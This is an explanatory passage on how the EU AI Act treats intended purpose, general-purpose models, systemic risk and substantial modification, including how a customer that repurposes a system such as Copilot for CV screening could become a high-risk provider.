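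Both terms describe AI systems, which have a purpose. The Act treats general-purpose models separately and defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, however the provider sells them. For the most capable of these models, it adds "systemic risk", which depends on what a model can do and how widely its effects could spread, not its purpose. Lawmakers added general-purpose models after the first draft, according to a commentary titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

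The operating scope corresponds fairly well to intended purpose. The threat model falls partly under foreseeable misuse and partly under systemic risk. Even though its refusals in Latvian are weak, a small model like Llama-3.1-8B probably falls outside the systemic risk category, which applies to models that match the most advanced ones.

The Act also has a counterpart to the rule that a new condition needs new evidence. A "substantial modification" includes an unplanned change to a system already on the market that alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. If the assessment covered only French, adding Latvian could count as one.

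Responsibility can also move to the customer. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company could then become a provider without realizing it, which one lawyer quoted in the article calls a potential "massive time bomb". An amending law has postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

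A change of language alone probably wouldn't make an AI system high-risk. If a company's staff used Copilot to write Latvian emails when Microsoft's documents listed only English, that use would be outside the system's intended purpose, but writing emails wouldn't make the system high-risk.
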